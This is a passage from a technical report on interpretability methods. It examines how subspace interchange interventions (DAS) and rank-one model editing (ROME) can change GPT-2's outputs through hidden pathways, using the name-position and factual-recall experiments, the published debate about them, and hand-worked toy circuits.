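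The second measure is interchange accuracy, the same idea as IIA. Makelov and colleagues define it slightly differently in the two versions of their paper. In the full version, a swap succeeds if the model predicts the repeated name. In the conference version, the model only has to rank the repeated name above the correct one, even if another word ranks higher than both. Both versions report the same figures.

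| What the swap replaces | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden activation of the layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its rowspace part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its nullspace part | 13.9% | 0.4% |
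| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The gradient direction, included for comparison, is the direction in which a small change to the residual stream most shifts the Name Movers' attention from one name to the other. Finding it involves no training on the model's answers.

### What the MLP swap does

Swapping the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, but swapping one direction inside it removes nearly half of the model's preference for that name. Removing the direction's nullspace part eliminates most of this effect. The direction's two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction expected from the toy example.

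These figures allow a rough estimate, not given in the paper, of where the effect comes from. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the movement along the rowspace part, and that each part is rescaled to length 1 before its own swap. Swapping along the learned direction moves the activation about 3.5 times as far along the rowspace part as swapping along that part alone. Given the lengths of the two parts, the prompts must differ about six times as much along the nullspace part as along the rowspace part. About five-sixths of the effect on the output then comes from variation that W_out would ordinarily discard. The distributions of real activations fit this estimate, since the nullspace part separates the two name orders much more clearly than the rowspace part does.

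The rowspace part is not completely dormant, though. Patching it alone gives an FLDD of 13.5%, while patching the whole layer gives −8%, so the layer's other directions must cancel its effect. The toy network's strict division into disconnected and dormant units holds only approximately in GPT-2 small.

Makelov and colleagues also measure what the MLP layer writes into the residual stream. Normally, the layer's output along the gradient direction depends only weakly on name order. After the swap, it depends strongly on name order, with the opposite sign. The swap therefore makes the layer send the Name Movers a signal that it hardly sends on real prompts.

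The patched MLP writes in roughly the same direction that DAS found in the residual stream. The hidden pathway is therefore short, running from the MLP's hidden activations to the residual stream, where the usual heads can read the result. The outcome of a realism check may depend on where it is made. The MLP's contribution is abnormal, but the residual stream after layer 8 may only have moved part of the way from the value typical of one name order towards the value typical of the other. A check on that stream alone could miss the abnormality in the MLP.

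### Why one direction can beat the whole vector

Swapping only the learned direction in the residual stream has a larger effect than swapping the whole residual vector, 140.7% against 123.6%, and it flips the answer in 74.8% of cases against 54.8%. This seems odd at first, because swapping the whole vector also carries over the source run's value along the learned direction. The paper doesn't discuss this discrepancy. It does suggest that the learned direction also does better than the gradient direction because it can influence all the later heads, including some backup Name Movers, while the gradient direction was computed from only three heads.

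Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the effects of orthogonal parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, which helps explain why swapping one direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole vector. If one direction accounts for 140.7% and the whole vector for 123.6%, the other 767 dimensions together must account for about −17%. Swapping only the one direction leaves out this opposing contribution.

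A short calculation, in neither version of the paper, shows why a search would find such a direction. Let Δ be the difference between the source vector and the base vector, let g be the gradient of the effect, and let θ be the angle between them. To a first approximation, swapping the whole vector has the effect

Δ · g = |Δ| |g| cos θ

Swapping along a direction v of length 1 has the effect (Δ · v)(v · g). This is largest when v lies halfway between Δ and g, and its value is then

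|Δ| |g| (1 + cos θ) / 2

Unless the two vectors are parallel, cos θ is less than 1, so the best single direction has a larger effect than the whole vector. This search rewards larger effects without limit, so it will tend towards that direction. The gradient direction did not come from such a search, and its effect is smaller than that of the whole vector.

The same formula covers the MLP direction. When θ is 90°, swapping the whole activation has no effect, but the halfway direction, which is an equal mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, still has half of the largest effect that a difference of that size could have. If the searches found the best directions and the approximation holds, the figures in the table imply an angle of about 38° in the residual stream and about 95° in the MLP. These angles are rough, because DAS has to find one direction for all pairs and the later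 layers aren't linear. Still, they suggest that the two directions differ in degree. The residual direction exaggerates an effect that the real difference between the prompts already has, while the MLP direction creates one that the real difference lacks.

### Random weights, more dimensions and small datasets

Layer 8 might handle name position in some way that earlier work missed, which would support the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues tested this by building an MLP with random weights and biases, scaled so that its output was about as large as the real layer's. They left the real layer in place because replacing it might have turned the model's text into nonsense. They fed the random MLP the same input, trained DAS on its hidden activations, and added to the real layer's output the change that the swap made in the random MLP's output.

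The resulting direction reduced the logit difference by more than the one from the trained layer. A random MLP has not learned anything about names, so an effect of this size is not evidence that the trained MLP has. The experiment shows that a swap in this layer would be expected to succeed whether or not the trained layer responds to name position, and that the layer's location matters more to the result than its contents.

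The researchers also tested the defence that the layer represents name position in many dimensions, so that a single direction gives a distorted picture. Swapping 100 dimensions instead of one raises FLDD in the MLP to 62% and accuracy to 13%. The researchers then split each of the 100 learned directions into its nullspace and rowspace parts and swapped the 200-dimensional space that these parts span. This space contains the original one, so the swap copies strictly more from the source, but FLDD falls to 17% and accuracy to 2%.

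The fall makes sense if the effect depends on mixing. When the swapped space contains both the nullspace and rowspace parts, each takes its own value from the source, and variation in one can no longer push the activation along the other. In the residual stream, the same procedure changes little. The 100-dimensional swap has an FLDD of 190% and an accuracy of 89%, and the 200-dimensional swap has an FLDD of 200% and an accuracy of 86%. Both FLDDs are far above the 123.6% for the whole vector, so the effect of the residual subspace becomes more exaggerated as the search is given more dimensions, even though the subspace passes the test.

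Overfitting is a third possible explanation. With a dataset of only two names and one template, DAS did much better on its training data than on the full test set. But the effect was largest in layer 8 and also high in neighbouring layers, some of which contain S-Inhibition heads or Name Movers, while in other layers it was small, though above zero. Too little data therefore makes overfitting worse, but a search can't produce a large effect in an arbitrary layer. The main results also come from names and templates that DAS had not seen.

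### Whether the residual direction is the one the model uses

The strongest evidence for the residual direction comes from the components before and after it. Its cosine similarity with the gradient direction, which measures what the Name Movers respond to, is about 0.78, where 1 means identical and two random directions in this space would typically have about 0.03. DAS found the residual direction without using the Name Movers' attention scores. The S-Inhibition heads are the only heads whose contribution along the residual direction differs between the two name orders, and the layer 8 MLP does not write to it on ordinary prompts. The signal therefore comes from the expected heads and reaches the expected readers. The direction also responds in ordinary web text, at words after which a repeated name is likely.

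The nullspace test is less informative here than in the MLP layer. Later components read every direction in the residual stream after layer 8, so Makelov and colleagues use directions that the three main Name Movers don't read. The queries of these heads read 192 of the 768 dimensions. The part of the learned direction within those dimensions has a length of 0.91, compared with about 0.5 for a random direction. Removing the small remainder could hardly have destroyed the effect. The remainder alone still has an FLDD of 13.9%, so it isn't really disconnected. This definition of the nullspace also assumes that the earlier account of the circuit is correct, while the MLP nullspace follows from the weights alone.

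### What a bottleneck rules out

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS at bottlenecks, places a signal cannot bypass, such as the residual stream, and checking results with evidence beyond their effect on the output. The S-Inhibition heads can send name position around the layer 8 MLP, but anything they write at the last token must be in the residual stream at that position when the Name Movers read it. A swap in the stream can therefore change that signal, while a swap in the MLP can at most add a second signal alongside it.

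A direction at a full bottleneck can be both causal and dormant. Makelov and colleagues deny this in the conference version of their paper, arguing that no earlier component could activate such a direction while avoiding the swap. In the toy network, the three hidden units are a full bottleneck, since the input has no other route to the output, yet the second unit is both causal and dormant. A bottleneck ensures that the signal passes through the vector, but some directions in the vector may still not vary on real inputs.

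The recommendation is still good, but for a narrower reason. Searching within a component that the signal must pass through avoids attributing the signal to a component it bypasses. The search can still choose a poor direction within the right component, and the 0.78 similarity helps assess that risk.

### Why an unused MLP should contain such a direction

Makelov and colleagues expect the same effect wherever one component sends a feature to another through the residual stream, with an MLP between them that the task doesn't use. Let w be the direction in the residual stream that carries the feature. Their argument has three steps.

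1. The MLP has a hidden direction that would write w if something activated it. In GPT-2 small, W_out has full rank in every layer, so for any w there is a hidden direction that W_out turns into w. Since the task doesn't use the layer, activity along this direction should depend little on the feature.
2. The nullspace of W_out contains a direction that does vary with the feature. The MLP receives the residual stream as input, so the feature is present before the nonlinearity. The nonlinearity could destroy it, but in practice it seems mostly to add noise.
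3. A mixture of the two directions uses the variation in the nullspace to write w.

The second step needs the most support, and the paper gives three kinds, one of which is geometric. For each layer, the researchers took 250,000 groups of four activations from ordinary text. They compared the relations between the activations before the nonlinearity with those after it and after projection onto the nullspace. A linear fit explained about 80% or more of the variation in every layer except the first. They also prove that if these relations held exactly, any two groups of activations that a flat boundary separates before the nonlinearity would remain separable in the nullspace.

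For a more direct test, they added or subtracted a random direction in the residual stream and trained a classifier to predict which they had done from the MLP's hidden activations. The classifier was right 83% of the time when the change was one-thousandth the length of the residual vector, and 99.6% of the time when it was one-tenth. A linear regression on the hidden activations explained, on average, 71% of the variance in the stream's value along random directions. Both tests use the complete hidden activation, not only its nullspace part, so the geometric result is the most relevant to the second step.

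The argument gives good reason to expect that all such layers contain a direction with some effect, but much less reason to expect that the effect will usually be large enough to mislead anyone. The size of the effect depends on how much the activations' component in the nullspace varies with the feature, and on how strongly W_out responds to the other half of the mixture. In the full version, Makelov and colleagues allow that the effect may be smaller than that of changing the feature in the input. In the conference version, they call the argument informal and say that they do not prove the claim. Besides name position, they demonstrate the effect only for factual recall, in the larger GPT-2 XL.

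### Whether 4% means that DAS found nothing

The original experiments date from November 2023. In January 2024, Wu and colleagues published a reply that included their own runs on GPT-2 small, using the same code to generate prompts. They trained each direction on 200 pairs and tested it on an unseen template. The residual direction after layer 8 reached an IIA of about 70% and the MLP direction about 4%, close to the original 74.8% and 4.2%. The two groups agree on the accuracy figures but disagree about how to interpret them. The argument from the shapes of the weight matrices should apply to any transformer whose MLP layers are wider than its residual stream, but the percentages come from a 2019 model and may differ in others.

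Wu and colleagues consider an IIA of 4% a failure to find any relevant structure. GPT-2 small gets the task right more than 90% of the time, and in their earlier work on Alpaca, another language model, they saw IIA values of around 85%. If a layer contributes almost nothing and DAS finds almost nothing there, the result is correct and the score will not mislead anyone.

Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Four heads write the name-position signal and three main heads read it, so changing a single contributor will rarely flip the answer, even if that contributor matters. If the effects add up, changing three components together would reliably flip the answer when each change alone removes about half of the preference for the right name. Swapping the residual stream is a stronger intervention because it replaces the combined result of all the earlier components.

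The reply's own data support this answer. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each layer 8 attention head separately, IIA was 0% for every head, including heads 6 and 10, the S-Inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as sources of the signal. IIA stayed below 20% for the two heads together and reached about 48% for the output of the whole attention block. A low IIA for one component therefore can't show that the component is irrelevant, because by the standard applied to the MLP, heads 6 and 10 would also contain nothing relevant.

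It doesn't follow that the MLP matters. Swapping the whole layer has the wrong effect, and a random MLP works just as well. The reply adds a little evidence against the layer by reporting that directions learned in the MLP's input and in its output reached an IIA of 0% in every layer. Any name-position signal the MLP passed to later heads would have to be in its output. But an effect as large as the one in the hidden activations could also produce an IIA near zero, so the IIA results can't settle whether the MLP matters.

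The nullspace part of the MLP direction clearly separates the two name orders, so the layer has information about name position, but W_out does not pass it on. Wu and colleagues' further conclusion that the MLP activations carry hardly any of this information is too strong, because IIA measures whether a swap controls the answer, not whether the information is present.

### What FLDD leaves out

The reply's objection to FLDD is that it can be large when behaviour doesn't change. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers this to 0.5025. If the repeated name has the rest of the probability, the logit difference falls from 0.02 to 0.01, so FLDD is 50% even though the model makes the same prediction with almost the same confidence.

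The arithmetic is correct, but the example is unlike the prompts in this experiment. With the average starting difference of 3.3, an FLDD of 46.7% means the odds for the right name fall from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. The model's confidence drops considerably, even though the most likely word stays the same.

The example does point to a real weakness in the average. FLDD is computed for each prompt and then averaged, so a prompt on which the model was nearly undecided can have a very large percentage and outweigh many typical prompts. Both groups describe values above 100% as a sign that the swap usually or on average produces the predicted answer. But the gradient direction has an FLDD of 111.5% and succeeds on only 45.1% of the pairs, so the average can't be taken as a summary of behaviour. Reporting the average logit difference before and after each swap would avoid the problem.

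Whether the MLP direction seems important depends on the measure. A researcher who requires a high IIA would discard it, but one who ranks components by their effect on the logit difference, as is common in activation patching, might well add the layer to the circuit, because the swap in this single layer removes almost half of the model's preference.

Finally, Wu and colleagues object to drawing conclusions from the distributions of activations. The nullspace part separates the two name orders better than the rowspace part does, but they argue that this is a correlation, and they cite earlier work in which neurons that tracked a concept had little or no effect on behaviour involving it. This criticism is fair when applied to the distributions alone, but the claim about the MLP direction also relies on interventions. The weights guarantee that the nullspace part has no effect by itself, and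 the swap along the rowspace part measures how much effect that part has with its own real values. The distributions are needed only to show which part differs between the prompts, which is a question about correlation.

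## Factual recall: a swap that changes an answer where the fact may not be stored

The MLP swap in the name-position experiment rarely changed the model's answer, so critics of the experiment could argue that DAS had found nothing there. Makelov and colleagues also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and there a swap of this kind does change the answer.

### One direction for each pair of facts

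The researchers took the first 1,000 entries of CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts for testing methods that edit models, and kept the facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly. They then paired facts that share a relation, such as two landmarks and the cities they stand in. This gave 40 pairs, five from each of eight relations.

If the base prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the source prompt is "The Colosseum is in", a successful swap makes the model answer "Rome" to the base prompt. The swap takes place at the last token of the landmark's name, because earlier work indicated that the model retrieves the fact there. DAS searches the hidden activations of one MLP layer for the direction whose swap most raises the logit for "Rome" relative to "Paris". To save computation, the researchers optimised a single vector instead of a full rotation and rescaled it to length 1 after each step.

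These swaps very often change the answer. The effect disappears when the researchers swap only the direction's rowspace part, which is the part that W_out passes on. Swapping the layer's whole hidden activation has almost no effect on the logit difference. The layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 small showed the same pattern, except that the swap there only lowered the model's confidence in its answer instead of switching it to the other answer.

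In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues compare each learned direction with the difference between the two subjects' activations. The direction's nullspace part has a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with that difference. The nullspace and rowspace parts are at right angles, so the rowspace part's similarity can be at most about 0.44, and they report about 0.4. The rowspace part is therefore relatively dormant, though these figures don't show that it is completely dormant. A similarity of 0.9 is very high for a space of 6,400 dimensions. The nullspace part is nearly a copy of the difference between these two activations, which suggests that the search fitted it to the pair.

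Independent evidence about what the layers ordinarily do is scarcer for factual recall than for name position. An earlier analysis of the name-position circuit found that the layer 8 MLP contributes little. For facts, the literature that Makelov and colleagues cite gives MLP layers a central role, and several layers may each supply part of an answer. A layer may therefore play a part in recall even if the full swap fails. The failure does show that the real difference between the two landmarks in that layer isn't enough to change the answer, although the swap along one direction is.

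### The objection from a single pair

Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse this design, for two reasons. First, the direction supports only the empty hypothesis that the model returns the source's answer. Any model that returns an answer fits this description, so they find it unsurprising that many directions appear to confirm it. Second, the researchers trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it overfits and would probably not work for any other landmark.

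The name-position experiment avoided both problems by testing on new names and a new template, and by counting outputs that copied the source's answer as failures.

A short calculation, which none of these papers makes, shows how much freedom a single pair gives the search. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation. A swap along a direction v of length 1 adds the vector

w = (Δ · v) v

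to the base. Both w · w and w · Δ equal (Δ · v)², so w · (Δ − w) = 0. The lines from the patched state to the two real activations therefore meet at a right angle, which places the patched state on a sphere with the base and source activations at opposite ends of a diameter. As v varies, the patched state can reach every point of that sphere. In the three-neuron network, for instance, all four patched states in the earlier table lie at a distance of √8 from (3, 0, 3), the midpoint between the two real states.

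With one pair, the real activations fix only the position and size of the sphere, and the optimiser can select any point on it. The intervention is formally an interchange but close to a synthetic edit that adds an optimised vector of limited length. Training on many pairs removes most of this freedom, because the same direction has to work for many values of Δ.

The overfitting objection therefore considerably limits what the results show. DAS was fitted separately to each of the 40 pairs, and nobody tested any of the directions on another fact. So the results don't show that DAS would find a misleading direction for a landmark's city if it were trained on many landmarks and tested on new ones. The conference version itself says that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

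The objection that the hypothesis is empty weakens this experiment less. "The model returns the source's answer" is trivially true when a swap carries over everything that determines the answer, as in the addition experiment of Pîslar and colleagues. But the hypothesis is false for this MLP layer as a whole, because swapping the entire layer doesn't make the model return the source's answer. A swap along one direction inside the layer makes the hypothesis look true. The experiment still shows that a swap can change a factual answer by using variation that W_out ordinarily discards, though it doesn't show how often this would mislead a careful researcher.

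### How ROME rewrites a fact

The same paper has a second line of evidence, which concerns permanent changes to a model's weights and doesn't depend on DAS. Meng and colleagues introduced rank-one model editing (ROME) in 2022 as a way to make a model give a new answer to a factual prompt while changing as little else as possible. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the method

1. chooses a *key* k, a hidden activation that represents the subject, for instance the average activation at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" over many prompts;
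2. finds a target output z, a vector that makes the model predict "Rome" if the MLP layer writes it at that token;
3. changes W_out so that it turns k into z.

The change has the form

W_out′ = W_out + a bᵀ

Here a bᵀ is the outer product of the vectors a and b, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of a times the j-th entry of b. For any hidden activation x, the edited layer outputs its usual result plus the fixed vector a scaled by b · x. Setting a = z − W_out k and requiring b · k = 1 makes the layer output the intended z for the key k.

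Many choices of b meet that requirement. Makelov and colleagues prove that ROME's choice minimises the variance of the added output, assuming ordinary hidden activations are normally distributed around zero. In effect, ROME chooses a b that responds to the Eiffel Tower and as little as possible to everything else.

### From a weight edit to a subspace intervention

A subspace swap also measures one number and adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the layer's output.

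| Intervention | Number it measures | Vector it adds to the MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| ROME edit | b · x | a |
| Swap along v | p_source − v · x | W_out v |
| Generalised intervention | −v · x | W_out v |

ROME can choose a and b separately, but a swap uses the same direction v for measuring and writing. A swap also requires v to have length 1, which limits the size of the change. Makelov and colleagues found that this limit matters in practice, so they compared ROME with the generalised intervention in the last row, which replaces the source's projection with zero and lets v have any length.

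In the three-neuron network, one vector can serve both purposes. We can treat the network's first two units as an MLP layer with output weights (0, 2). (The numbers in this example come from direct calculation.) On input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0) and the layer outputs 0. To make it output 4 when x is 1, ROME can take k = (1, 0), a = 4 and b = (1, 0), which changes the output weights to (4, 2). The edit connects the first unit to the output, which it did not affect before.

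The generalised intervention gets the same result without changing the weights. With v = (√2, −√2), it turns (x, 0) into (−x, 2x), and the output is 4x. The first entry of v reads the input from a unit that the output weights ignore, and the second writes the result to a unit that is normally inactive. If the first entry were zero, the intervention would leave the activations unchanged. A vector of length 1 in the same direction as v would give an output of only x.

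In GPT-2 XL, the best approximation to a ROME edit has the same structure:

v = α W_out⁺ a + u

W_out⁺ a is the shortest hidden vector that W_out turns into a, and α is a scaling factor. This part makes the intervention write in ROME's direction. The vector u lies in the nullspace of W_out, so it can't change the direction the layer writes in. It can therefore be chosen to make v · x match ROME's measurement, b · x, as closely as possible, up to sign and scale.

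For each of their fact pairs, Makelov and colleagues used ROME to give one fact the other's answer, and calculated the closest intervention. They compared the two methods by *rewrite score* (the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase), by the directions of v and b, and by the total variance each method adds to the layer's output. In layers 20 to 35, the methods are very similar on all of these measures. Without the nullspace part u, every rewrite score is below 0.001.

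The low scores partly follow from the construction, because the researchers chose u to do the measuring and left the remaining part of v at its shorter length. The result shows that this intervention depends on its nullspace part, but it doesn't rule out a different intervention within the rowspace that also succeeds. The close match between v and b is more informative, because it suggests that ROME also identifies the subject largely from variation that the original W_out would have discarded.

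In this report's terms, the generalised intervention is a synthetic edit because it copies nothing from another input. It sets the projection to zero only if v has length 1. In the small example, it multiplies the projection by −3. The near-equivalence therefore links ROME to an intervention related to the subspace swap, not to the swap itself.

There is an exact link in the other direction. For any swap along v, Makelov and colleagues construct a rank-one edit with

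a = (Δ · v) W_out v

and any b whose product with the base activation is 1. The edited layer then writes exactly what it would write after the swap, at the token where the swap takes place. Unlike the swap, the edit also acts at every other token, so the researchers checked whether this changes the model's predictions. The differences were negligible, and the two methods had similar success rates across layers. A swap that changes a fact through a hidden pathway therefore comes with a weight edit that does nearly the same, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

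### Where editing works and where tracing points

Makelov and colleagues offer this to explain a puzzle reported by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. ROME edits layers chosen with the help of *causal tracing*, the noise-based form of activation patching that Zhang and Nanda later examined. In one example, adding noise to the subject "The Space Needle" reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Restoring a layer's intact activations recovers some of the lost probability, and the share recovered is that layer's tracing effect. If this effect shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best in the layers where the effect is large.

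Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, recalls correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect around each layer by restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time, and they used ROME to edit the fact at nine layers separately. Many facts appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. Yet ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last.

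The tracing effect hardly helped to predict whether an edit would succeed. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages are hard to interpret because when almost every edit succeeds, little variation is left for tracing to explain, and much of the variance explained by the choice of layer probably comes from failures in the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning one or five layers with a limit on how far any weight could change, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more variance for tracing to explain,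 but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL and on a second dataset.

They themselves suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. They found this surprising because rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that where information enters the residual stream should matter.

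The comparison with subspace interventions makes this less surprising. A ROME edit works only if the hidden activations distinguish the subject from others and later layers respond to the vector it writes. Both conditions can hold even if the edited layer never stored the fact. The second condition probably also explains the failures in the last layer, since the edit writes mainly at the subject's last token and no later attention head can carry the new information to the end of the prompt.

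This explanation goes further than the direct evidence. Makelov and colleagues showed the near-equivalence in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. Those layers start just above the peak near layer 16 that Zhang and Nanda found in the same model using noise. Hase and colleagues obtained their main results in GPT-J and found that editing works in early layers too. They caution that their conclusions may not hold for larger models.

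The claim that a fact is absent from a layer is also uncertain, because it depends on causal tracing. Tracing copies real values into a run that noise has already pushed away from ordinary activations. Hase and colleagues found the strongest link between tracing and editing when they trained the model to give the right answer to a prompt with the same kind of noise, and they attribute the link to the noisy input. Tracing may therefore partly measure how the model recovers from noise, which could explain some of its disagreement with editing. Replacing activations with zeros gave the same overall result, but that is also a synthetic edit.

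### Changing a model and explaining it

Makelov and colleagues don't treat a ROME edit that opens a new pathway as spurious, because editing is supposed to change the model and the new pathway may be what the editor wants. But a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer held the original fact. To locate the fact, an experiment has to use the pathway that the model already used.

Hase and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their correlations. Causal tracing concerns where a model carries information during a run, while editing concerns where changing the weights works. Many researchers had supported claims about location by editing the place they had found and checking that the behaviour changed. Hase and colleagues object that this test doesn't show whether the same edit would have worked elsewhere, or whether edits succeed more often where the localisation is stronger.

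The pathway can still matter to someone editing the model. The comparison between ROME and the subspace intervention used only rewrite scores and measures of how similar the two changes are. Makelov and colleagues say that a fuller evaluation would test other facts that should change with the edited one, and they cite studies in which edits often failed to change such facts. For example, a new pathway that responds to the words "Eiffel Tower" might not change the model's answer to the question of which famous tower stands in Paris.

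A swap along a learned direction and the corresponding ROME edit write the same vector into the residual stream at the swapped token, but a realism check on the MLP layer's hidden activation can give different results for them. The check could flag the swap, which may put the hidden activation in a state that no real input produces. It would always pass the edit, which changes only the weights after the hidden activation and leaves the activation exactly as the unedited model would compute it. This limits what the check can establish, because neither intervention is evidence that the layer stored the fact.

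## Adding an average difference and swapping real values in the same small circuit

The directions in the name-position and factual-recall experiments were found by searching for ones that affected the answer. An edit can also activate a hidden pathway without such a search. Grant and colleagues show this in a circuit small enough to calculate by hand, using a mean-difference edit, which adds the difference between two class averages to an activation. Swapping real values along the same direction in the same circuit allows a direct comparison of the two interventions.

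### The circuit

The circuit takes an activation of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and computes three hidden units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The score is the sum of the three units. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Real inputs produce only four activations, two for each class.

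| Real state | Activation | Units 1, 2, 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The network therefore has two ordinary ways of reaching the answer A, through unit 1 for A1 and unit 2 for A2. Unit 3 is inactive in all four states.

### Adding the mean difference

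The average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). The difference between them is

δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5)

Adding δ to B1 gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 stay at zero, unit 3 rises to 0.5, and the score is 0.5. Adding δ to B2 gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which raises unit 1 to 0.25 and leaves the other two at zero. Both B states now count as A, so the edit has a perfect success rate. But for B1, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which no real input activates. Grant and colleagues conclude that the experiment doesn't support claims about the model's natural mechanism.

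Their argument concerns B1. The B2 edit looks much better, because it gives the three hidden units exactly their A1 values, so anything later in the network would receive the same vector as on a real input. The edited activation itself still never occurs on a real input, since h₁ and h₂ are both 0.5 and real inputs always set each to 0 or 1. Unit 1's input is also made up differently. For A1, the weighted input of 0.75 comes entirely from h₁. After the edit, h₁ supplies 0.375 and h₂ supplies 0.125. The remaining 0.25 comes from what is left of h₄, which is nonzero only for B2, so the edited state counts as A partly because of a feature that neither A state has.

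The edit fails on B1 because of the direction of δ rather than its size, since no multiple of δ turns B1 into A without also activating unit 3. (This calculation and the others in this section are not in the paper unless attributed to it.) Up to two-thirds of full strength, all three units are inactive and the answer is still B. Unit 3 becomes active above two-thirds, unit 2 only above full strength, and unit 1 only above double strength.

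B2, by contrast, sits exactly at unit 1's threshold, so adding any positive multiple of δ, however small, changes the output to A. The success on B2 is therefore weak evidence that δ captures the difference between the classes.

### Swapping along the same direction

Rescaled to length 1 for a subspace swap, δ becomes v = (1, 1, 0, −1)/√3. Up to the factor √3, the projection of an activation on v is

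p = h₁ + h₂ − h₄

This is 1 for both A states, 0 for B1 and −1 for B2. Either A state gives the same result as the source, so this example uses A1.

For B1, the swap raises p from 0 to 1. The patched state is (1/3, 1/3, 1, −1/3), all three units are silent, and the answer remains B. For B2, the swap raises p twice as far, from −1 to 1. The patched state is (2/3, 2/3, 1, 1/3). Unit 1 is 1/3, unit 2 is 1/6, and the score is 0.5, so the answer changes to A.

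Neither swap activates unit 3. The sum inside that unit is p − h₃, and a swap from an A state sets p to 1 and leaves h₃ at 1, so the sum is exactly zero for every base. The mean-difference edit instead sets B1's p to 1.5, a value that no real state has. Here, copying from a real source keeps the activation within the range that real inputs cover along the swapped direction, as defenders of the method want.

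The swap adds two-thirds of δ to B1 and four-thirds of δ to B2, which average to δ. More generally, swaps along a mean-difference direction add exactly the mean difference when averaged over all pairs of source and base. The synthetic edit adds this average to every input, whereas the swap adjusts the amount to each input. The edit therefore adds too much to B1 and too little to B2.

But the better-behaved intervention succeeds on only one of the two B states, and the state it produces there is also unnatural. Units 1 and 2 are active together, which never happens for a real A state, and unit 1 is a third higher than its largest natural value. A researcher who checked only whether units that are silent on real inputs had become active would miss both problems.

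### Copying a single coordinate

The trouble may come from the direction v mixing three coordinates. Copying single coordinates avoids this, and each coordinate of the patched state then has a value that real inputs produce.

Copying h₁ from A1 into B1 gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is A1 itself, so the intervention is as realistic as possible and the answer changes through the normal route. The same copy into B2 gives (1, 0, 1, 1), where unit 1 reaches 0.75, three times its highest natural value and above the score of any real state. This happens because h₁ and h₄ both feed into unit 1, and the copied h₁ = 1 normally occurs with h₄ = 0, but B2 has h₄ = 1.

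Copying can also activate the silent unit. Copying h₁ from A1 into A2 gives (1, 1, 1, 0), which activates all three units and produces a score of 2. Both source and base belong to class A, and each coordinate has a value found in that class, yet unit 3 is twice as active as after the mean-difference edit. The answer was already A, so a test based on changed answers would not detect this activation.

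| Intervention | Patched state | Units 1, 2, 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 plus δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 plus δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Swap along v, A1 into B1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1, −1/3) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Swap along v, A1 into B2 | (2/3, 2/3, 1, 1/3) | 1/3, 1/6, 0 | 0.5 |
| Copy h₁, A1 into B2 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0.75, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| Copy h₂, A2 into B2 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 |
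| Copy h₁, A1 into A2 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 2 |

A ReLU unit responds to a weighted sum of its inputs, so an unusual combination of real values can push it as far as an unusual value can.

Grant and colleagues have an example of their own in which copying one real value misleads. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the decision depends on the sign of y. On real inputs h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel, and the decision comes from h₃ and h₄. The base is (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Copying only h₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, exactly the source's value. A researcher might conclude that h₂ carries the decision. Copying h₁ and h₂ together leaves y at 1, as it should. The paper considers such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, though it could arise where the inputs to the layer vary in only a few directions.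 The same doubt came up over reading the three-neuron linear network as x − x + x.

### How often this happens in language models

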